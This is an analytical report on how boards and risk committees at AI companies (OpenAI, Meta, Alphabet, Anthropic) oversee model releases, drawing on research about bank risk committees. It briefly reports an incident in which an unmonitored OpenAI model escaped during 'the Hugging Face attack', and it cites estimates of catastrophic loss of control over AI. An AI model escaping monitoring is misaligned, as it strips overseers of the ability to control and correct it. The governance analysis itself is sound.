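They first looked at the financial crisis. In 2006, 24 of the 61 large banks in their sample had a risk committee. After adjusting for differences such as size, complexity and capital, they found no evidence that these banks had lower risk, smaller loan losses or better share returns in 2007 and 2008. The banks with committees earned less profit relative to their assets. Missing data left only 77 yearly observations, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Aebi and colleagues, whose results on reporting lines looked striking, also found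 no link between risk committees and share returns in the crisis.

Stulz and colleagues then compared banks before and after they adopted a committee, using data from 2003 to 2018. They treated a committee set up before 2010 as voluntary and any later one as a response to the law. The two groups had quite different results:

| | Committee adopted before 2010 | Committee adopted in 2010 or later |
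|---|---|---|
| Tail risk (losses on the worst trading days) | Lower | No significant change |
| Ordinary ups and downs in the share price | Larger | No significant change |
| Share returns | Lower | No significant change |
| Bad loans, where the committee had more risk expertise | Fewer | No significant change |

The result for the later group agrees with the earlier finding by Balasubramanyan and colleagues that the law didn't reduce risk at the banks it forced to change. Stulz and colleagues report lower risk for the voluntary group, but this depends on the measure of risk, since the shares became more volatile overall even though losses on their worst days shrank. In a 2021 draft, Stulz and colleagues concluded that setting up a committee doesn't reduce a bank's risk on average.

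The clearest benefit came with expertise. When half the members of a voluntary committee had relevant expertise, bad loans were lower by 0.25% of assets than when none did. This is a large difference, because bad loans averaged only 0.5% of assets at banks with committees in 2006. These banks also earned better returns for the risk they took. However, the definition of expertise was generous, and a business degree or experience as a finance chief was enough. Stulz and colleagues excluded from the measure any members who also sat on the audit committee.

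As with the research on chief risk officers, these results may show only that careful banks set up committees early and chose knowledgeable members. Lower risk is also an imperfect test of whether a committee works, as Stulz and colleagues recognise. Directors who trust the figures they receive might sensibly let a bank take more risk. Similarly, a good committee at an AI company could approve a release that an ill-informed one would have blocked as a precaution.

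In *Voluntary risk management committee formation*, Hines and Peters (2015) looked for short-term changes in risk, profit and the use of derivatives at financial institutions that had voluntarily set up a risk management committee, and found no consistent evidence of improvement. They thought the results fit better with the view that these committees mainly make a company look responsible to outsiders.

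The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Hines and Peters examined short-term effects, and a new committee may need several years to learn what to ask. Boards may also set up committees mostly for appearances, with only those that have expert members becoming useful. Risk committees spread even among banks that weren't legally required to have one. By 2018, 54% of the banks below $10 billion in the study by Stulz and colleagues had one. Their boards may have found the committees valuable, or they may not have wanted to go without one when other banks had them.

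These studies give an AI company little reason to expect much from a new committee alone, especially one its board didn't want, but some reason to care about who sits on it. They can't show how a risk committee compares with a well-run combined committee, because some of the banks without a risk committee left risk to the audit committee, while others discussed it as a full board.

### What risk committees do with their time

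Stulz and colleagues interviewed 19 committee chairs in 2017, including 14 at banks and savings institutions, to find out whether risk committees do real work. The interviews averaged more than two hours. All 18 chairs who answered a question about their main contact named the chief risk officer, and no chair described a chief executive obstructing these conversations. One chair said it was essential that either person could call the other when something was going on.

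A chair who calls the risk officer directly depends less on what the chief executive chooses to pass on. Fewer chairs discussed whether they also spoke to the risk officer's staff. Among those who clearly spoke to the staff, about two-thirds said they did so without the risk officer or the chief executive taking part. At an AI company, such conversations would let a director ask the person who ran a test whether the summary of it was fair.

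The chairs also said they rarely disagreed with management about risk policy, giving an average answer of 1.7 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5. The risk officer and the chair may settle most problems before a meeting, or the committees may not challenge managers very hard. The interviews don't show which explanation is right, because the chairs were describing their own work and came from only 19 of the 203 companies the researchers had identified.

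None of the chairs wanted to return risk to the audit committee, even at banks that had separated the two only because the law required it. Some thought the audit committee already had too much to do. But the researchers didn't interview anyone who chaired a combined committee, who might have defended that arrangement just as firmly.

Separate committees have surprisingly little time for anything other than regulation. The chairs said that regulatory matters, such as preparing for inspections and stress tests, took up an average of 54% of their meetings. If an AI company's risk committee had the same burden and met four times a year for three hours, it would have about five and a half hours a year for everything else. If the company released a major model every 110 days, the pace that Gomez and colleagues estimated, the directors could spend about 1 hour and 40 minutes on each model.

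AI companies face far fewer rules than banks, so their boards don't have this burden yet. But lawmakers who want directors to concentrate on dangerous models should be careful about how many reports they require them to review. A long list of duties could fill a risk committee's agenda, just as the quarterly accounts fill an audit committee's.

Quarterly meetings are also too infrequent for release decisions. A serious finding can arrive on any day, so it would wait about six weeks on average for the next scheduled meeting. The committee must therefore be able to meet within a day or two, and the risk officer needs the right to call that meeting without asking the chief executive.

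### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's safety and security committee initially included people whose work it was supposed to review. Bajwa and Sriram reported for Reuters in May 2024 that Sam Altman would lead it with three other directors. Its other members included the company's chief scientist and head of security. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. The European rule for significant banks would have barred executives from membership.

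The first task of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee was to evaluate and further develop the company's safety practices over 90 days. Its members would later oversee practices they had helped to shape, so they would be reviewing their own work even though the committee was separate from the audit committee. Separating risk from audit solves this problem only if someone else checks the risk committee's work. For example, OpenAI's internal auditors or an outside firm could review the practices and report to a different group of directors.

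In September 2024, OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee independent of management. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee, and it gained authority, together with the full board, to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee would stay under the non-profit foundation and could order safeguards, up to halting a release.

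On paper, the committee now has more power than a typical bank risk committee, which mainly advises the board and oversees management's processes. The outside assessors who arrived in late 2026 can also bring disputes to it. But the committee's power to stop a release is useful only if it learns of problems in time, and OpenAI's November 2026 policy provides only that a board committee "may" review decisions. A stronger rule would require the committee to see the full evaluation results before every major release and to record whether it objected.

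Outsiders also can't tell how often the committee has used its power. When OpenAI announced the August 2026 training pause, it didn't say who had made the decision. If directors pressed for the pause, that would be good evidence that the committee works, but if they only learned of it afterwards, the committee's formal powers would look much less impressive. OpenAI could publish how often the committee met, how many releases it reviewed and how many it delayed without revealing anything confidential about a model.

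### Meta and Alphabet

Meta's board has one committee for audit and risk and a separate one for privacy. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, required the privacy committee in a 2019 order after the company misled users about their control over personal data. The committee must approve the compliance officers who run Meta's privacy programme, and only the committee can remove them. Few risk officers at AI companies have this much protection from the chief executive.

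The arrangement is a useful model because it gives the separate committee a specific power over specific people, but it covers only privacy. A Meta employee who found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon wouldn't get the same protection. Meta wouldn't need a regulator's order to give a committee the same control over the person who assesses its models.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, agreed in 2025 to settle a shareholder lawsuit by setting up a board committee for risk and compliance, separate from its audit committee. The lawsuit concerned alleged breaches of competition law, not the dangers of AI models. Given this origin, the committee's directors might spend most of their time on competition cases and little on what the next Gemini model can do, even though both are risks to the company.

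Google DeepMind develops its frontier models inside Alphabet, which also sells advertising, phones and cloud computing. The 2015 code for credit institutions lets a bank within a larger group rely on the group's committees if its own board is satisfied with them. An AI laboratory that relied on its group's committee would need someone to check that the committee gives its models enough time despite the group's other businesses.

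Alphabet accepted its committee under legal pressure, so it is closer to the banks that set up committees after 2010, which showed no fall in risk, than to those that did so by choice. Shareholders who want a better result could ask which committee members have experience evaluating AI models, and whether the person in charge of Alphabet's evaluations can contact those members directly.

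## Whether non-executive directors are independent in practice

A board committee can restrain a chief executive only if its members are willing to disagree with him. The legal tests of independence list ties that disqualify a person, such as a recent job at the company or a consulting fee from it. Anyone without those ties passes, whether or not they would challenge the chief executive.

Suppose an AI company appoints a retired software executive to its board. She has never worked for the company or advised it for a fee, so she would probably pass the New York Stock Exchange's independence test and the federal one for audit committees. But she owns $10 million of the company's shares, went to university with the chief executive, and keeps her seat because the founder votes for her every year. She has never trained a model and learns about new ones from management's slides. Each of these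 facts could make her slow to object to a release.

### Shares and friendships

The federal independence test excludes people who control a company, but a director with $10 million of shares in a large AI developer is far from controlling it. If delaying a launch lowers the share price by 2%, that director loses $200,000. A risk officer with the same stake would lose as much but only advises on the delay, while the director may have a vote on it.

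Owning shares doesn't always make directors lenient. In the experiment with 56 audit committee members, those with long-term stock options were more likely to support the auditor. Much depends on how soon a director can sell. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and most existing holders have to keep at least some of theirs for up to 180 days, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). For the founders and the largest holders, the period is up to 365 days. A director who can sell everything after six months has little financial reason to worry about a danger that may take three years to appear.

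Friendships are harder to regulate. In *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009), Hwang and Kim looked for social ties between directors and chief executives at large US companies, such as attending the same university or serving in the same branch of the military. Many boards that were independent by the usual standard were not once these ties were counted. Boards that were also socially independent paid their chief executives less and linked pay and dismissal more closely to performance. The study can't show that friendship caused the difference, because a powerful chief executive might both bring friends onto the board and obtain higher pay. It also measured pay and dismissals, which are easier to observe than a director's willingness to delay a dangerous product.

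An AI company would find it hard to avoid all social ties between its directors and its chief executive. Few people understand frontier models well, and many of them have studied or worked together. A ban on directors with such ties could exclude much of the expertise the board needs. The company could instead publish the ties and keep directors who are close to the chief executive off the committee that reviews releases.

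### Founders who control the votes

Shareholders can usually replace directors. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes because many of his shares carry ten votes each, so he can decide who sits on the board even if every other shareholder disagrees. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held a joint majority of the votes at Alphabet through similar shares.

Meta's case is more worrying than Alphabet's because Zuckerberg is also the chief executive. A director who tries to delay one of Meta's models depends on him to keep her seat at the next election, even if he never threatens her and she passes every test of independence. Alphabet's founders no longer run the company day to day, so a director there could oppose the chief executive and still keep her seat if the founders supported her.

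If investors want a faster release, a founder with most of the votes can also protect directors who prefer to wait. But those directors have little protection if the founder wants the faster release.

### Information and expertise

Even a determined director can't object to something she doesn't know about. During the Hugging Face attack, nobody was monitoring the OpenAI model that escaped, so managers couldn't have warned the board as it happened. A director could have asked beforehand about unmonitored training runs, but only if she knew that companies don't monitor every run.

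Evidence from banks suggests that appointing experts may not solve the problem. In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014), Minton, Taillard and Williamson found that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2008 crisis and performed worse during it. The researchers think the experts supported risks that seemed good for shareholders at the time.

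This seems to conflict with the finding by Stulz and colleagues that banks had fewer bad loans when their voluntary risk committees had more expertise. But Minton and colleagues looked at independent directors across the whole board, not only those on a risk committee. An expert whose job is to look for risks may behave differently from one who helps set the bank's strategy. Banks in both studies also chose their own directors, so a bank that wanted to take complicated risks may have recruited people who understood them.

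An AI company could make a similar mistake by appointing a well-known researcher who is as keen on the next model as the people building it. That director would understand the safety evaluation but might still approve a weak one. Experience of finding faults in safety tests is probably more useful to the committee that reviews releases than experience of building models.

OpenAI's directors have varied backgrounds. According to Inside Philanthropy, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee includes Paul Nakasone, who led the National Security Agency, and Adam D'Angelo, a former chief technology officer of Facebook. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a safety researcher. In July 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez and Robin Vince, the chief executives of the banks Nubank and BNY, would join the board. Vince was once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs, so he should know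 how bank managers can weaken a risk function, though he may never have examined an AI model.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The best-known test of outside directors at an AI company came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, its chief executive. The board had six members: three co-founders (Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever) and three independent directors (D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner). According to *Non-profit motives*, a majority of directors could add or remove board members, and the board answered only to itself. The independent directors therefore needed one more vote for a majority, which Sutskever provided.

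This board was formally very independent. It governed a charity, so its directors couldn't take a share of the earnings, and no shareholder could vote them out. The directors also acted against a powerful chief executive, which many boards with more independent members never do.

Altman returned within days. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* attributes this to Microsoft, a powerful investor and supplier, and to a workforce that OpenAI could not replace. Only one of the six directors, D'Angelo, stayed on the board. Altman rejoined it a few months later, along with three new directors.

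The directors had the legal power to dismiss him but depended on people who didn't accept the decision. If most of the staff had left, the board would have had few people to run the company. A board committee that stops a release could face the same problem if researchers and investors side with the chief executive. The committee would be in a stronger position if it could publish a clear reason, such as a failed test.

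The episode is a limited test of safety oversight. As far as is publicly known, the dispute was about whether the directors could trust Altman, not about blocking a particular model. Staff may also be less willing to threaten to leave over a two-month delay than over the loss of their chief executive. But the episode may have taught later directors that opposing Altman could cost them their seats.

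### Two boards with mostly the same members

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, controls the company that develops and sells OpenAI's models. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. These terms are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed when it restructured that October.

When OpenAI's directors decide safety and security issues, they must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026), from a group that scrutinises the restructuring, calls this rule the most important of the 20 concessions that California and Delaware obtained. The rule would be hard to enforce, because nobody can observe why a director voted a certain way. It may also not apply if managers present a launch date as a purely commercial question.

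The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent. Independent directors can't be employees or managers, and they must have no relationship that could compromise their judgement. But the board decides whether a relationship is serious enough to disqualify a director, so directors judge one another's independence. Boards of listed companies make similar judgements, but the stock exchange also rules out certain ties automatically.

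According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by campaigners who oppose the arrangement, only two of the Foundation's 11 directors don't also sit on the company's board. OpenAI's own pages support that count. *Our structure* named eight directors in June 2026, and the Foundation has announced three more since.

| Foundation directors | Role on the company's board |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman | Directors |
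| David Vélez, Robin Vince (from July 2026) | Directors |
| Zico Kolter | Non-voting observer |
| Paul Christiano (from September 2026) | Non-voting observer |

OpenAI says the overlap helps the mission and commercial success advance together and avoids "fragmented governance". Two boards with different members could give the company conflicting instructions about a release. However, a nonprofit scholar writing in The Conversation argued in February that directors who serve on both boards can hardly oversee themselves. Suppose nine of them approve a company budget that depends on a spring launch. If the Foundation's board later considers delaying that launch, the same nine would have to put their own plan at risk to do so.

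The Foundation still appoints every director, so the article goes too far when it also argues that owning only 26% of the company means the Foundation has given up nearly three-quarters of its control. But the size of the stake may affect the decisions of the Foundation's directors. The stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, so a 2% fall in the company's value would have cost the Foundation $2.6 billion. Its directors can't keep that money for themselves, but they may think of the grants it could have paid for. A risk officer who plans to donate her shares has the same reason to avoid a delay, and the Foundation's directors would still have it if they left the company's board.

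Some directors may have business ties as well. The campaigners, citing evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, say that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares. They also point out that Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. OpenAI lists Taylor and D'Angelo as independent directors.

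If D'Angelo owns Cerebras shares, he has a possible conflict of interest on the Safety and Security Committee, because a decision to delay a model could reduce OpenAI's demand for chips. This doesn't show that he or Taylor has put his own interests first, and D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. OpenAI could reassure outsiders by publishing how its board judged each tie and which votes the directors recused themselves from.

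Kolter has some protection against being poorly informed. As the safety committee's chair, he can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He also receives the information the board regularly gets and anything else it receives about AI safety. But this doesn't help if managers leave something out of the board's papers.

The state has also had trouble getting information. The memorandum lets the attorney general's office meet senior OpenAI staff every quarter. A year later, the attorney general complained that OpenAI had answered his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and published a detailed technical report, and no court has tested the claims. The attorney general is suing both the Foundation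 and the company, so the nine directors who serve on both boards now have to oversee the company's safety practices while both organisations defend those practices in court.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

The memorandum required OpenAI to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board within a year. On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center. He is also a technical adviser to the US government, for which he has worked on evaluating frontier models.

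The campaigners accept that this met the requirement, but only barely. It clearly meets Delaware's version, which requires at least two directors who don't serve on the company's board, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. California's version is less clear. It requires one "current" director, besides the committee's chair, to serve only the Foundation, and OpenAI had promised that a second director would "transition" to that role. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, appointing a newcomer doesn't satisfy it. The difference matters because moving an existing director into the role would also have reduced the number of people on both boards.

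A company that wanted a quiet director would be unlikely to choose Christiano. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He said these numbers were his own beliefs and didn't come from a precise model. He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

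He said he joined because he believed OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". He added that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. By that standard, his presence on the committee is not itself evidence that OpenAI is safe.

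His former job wouldn't disqualify him under the New York Stock Exchange's test, because he left OpenAI more than three years ago. The Foundation's announcement doesn't mention whether he still owns equity from that time. The recusals it describes apply to his government post, where he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations, and don't limit what he can do as a director.

Christiano has spent years looking for ways models could be dangerous, which addresses part of the problem with expert directors. But he is one of 11 Foundation directors and has no vote on the company's board. He has more influence through the safety committee, which can halt a release, if he can persuade its other members.

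### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has tried to separate the choice of directors from the people who profit from the company. It is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a public purpose. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form permits directors to consider the public but doesn't make them accountable to it. A trust with five trustees is supposed to provide that accountability.

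Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove certain directors. It was to elect one of the company's five directors at first and a majority over time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. It can now elect four of seven. The share pays nothing, so the trustees don't gain from it when Anthropic's value rises.

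Anthropic's trust solves one problem that Meta has, because neither the chief executive, Dario Amodei, nor the founders can simply vote out the majority of the board. A director elected by the trust can oppose Amodei and still keep her seat if the trustees support her.

But the trustees' main power is to choose directors, and their share generally gives them no vote on other matters that go to shareholders. In an announcement of a new trustee, Anthropic described the trust's role as selecting directors and advising the board and the company's leaders. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous, they could advise against releasing it and replace directors who ignored them, but the model might be released before they could do so. They would also need to know about the danger. The power to choose directors doesn't in itself give them access to test results, and they are further removed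 from the company's research than the directors are.

The founders also jointly hold a share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Each remaining founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. In 2023, OpenAI's staff helped defeat its board by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff would have a formal way to do something similar if the founders agreed.

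The people who can overrule the trustees also have large financial interests. Dario Amodei held about 245 million shares at the end of September, including some options, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price of $83. A 2% fall in the share price would cost him about $400 million, although he has pledged to give most of his shares away. Anthropic could argue that its founders care more about its mission than outside investors do, and that their votes protect the company from pressure to grow faster. The arrangement depends on that staying true, and would work badly if the founders themselves needed restraining.

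At Anthropic, a manager also helps choose directors. Nasdaq exempts companies with a controlling shareholder from some of its independence rules, and Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating and governance committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. She is the chief executive's sister, and her seat lets her influence who will supervise them both. The trust's right to elect four directors limits her influence, but she may still affect which candidates the trustees consider.

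The board's safety and risk committee had two members when Anthropic filed for its share offering: Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has useful experience from an industry that must prove its products are safe before selling them. But neither man made his career in AI research, so they probably depend on Anthropic's staff or outside advisers to tell them whether a test was good enough. Mowshowitz similarly thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety, though Anthropic lists AI safety among its trustees' areas of expertise.

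*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three resolve conflicts in favour of financial interests, despite their different structures. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is a counterexample. But OpenAI hasn't said what part its directors played, so the decision is better evidence about its managers than about its board.

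Anthropic's structure will change once most of the founders have left. Their special share will disappear, and directors will serve three-year terms in three groups instead of all facing election at once. The trust could then have more influence, because the founders could no longer join with employees to overrule it. Longer terms would give directors more time to oppose management before seeking re-election, but would also delay replacing a director who never objected.
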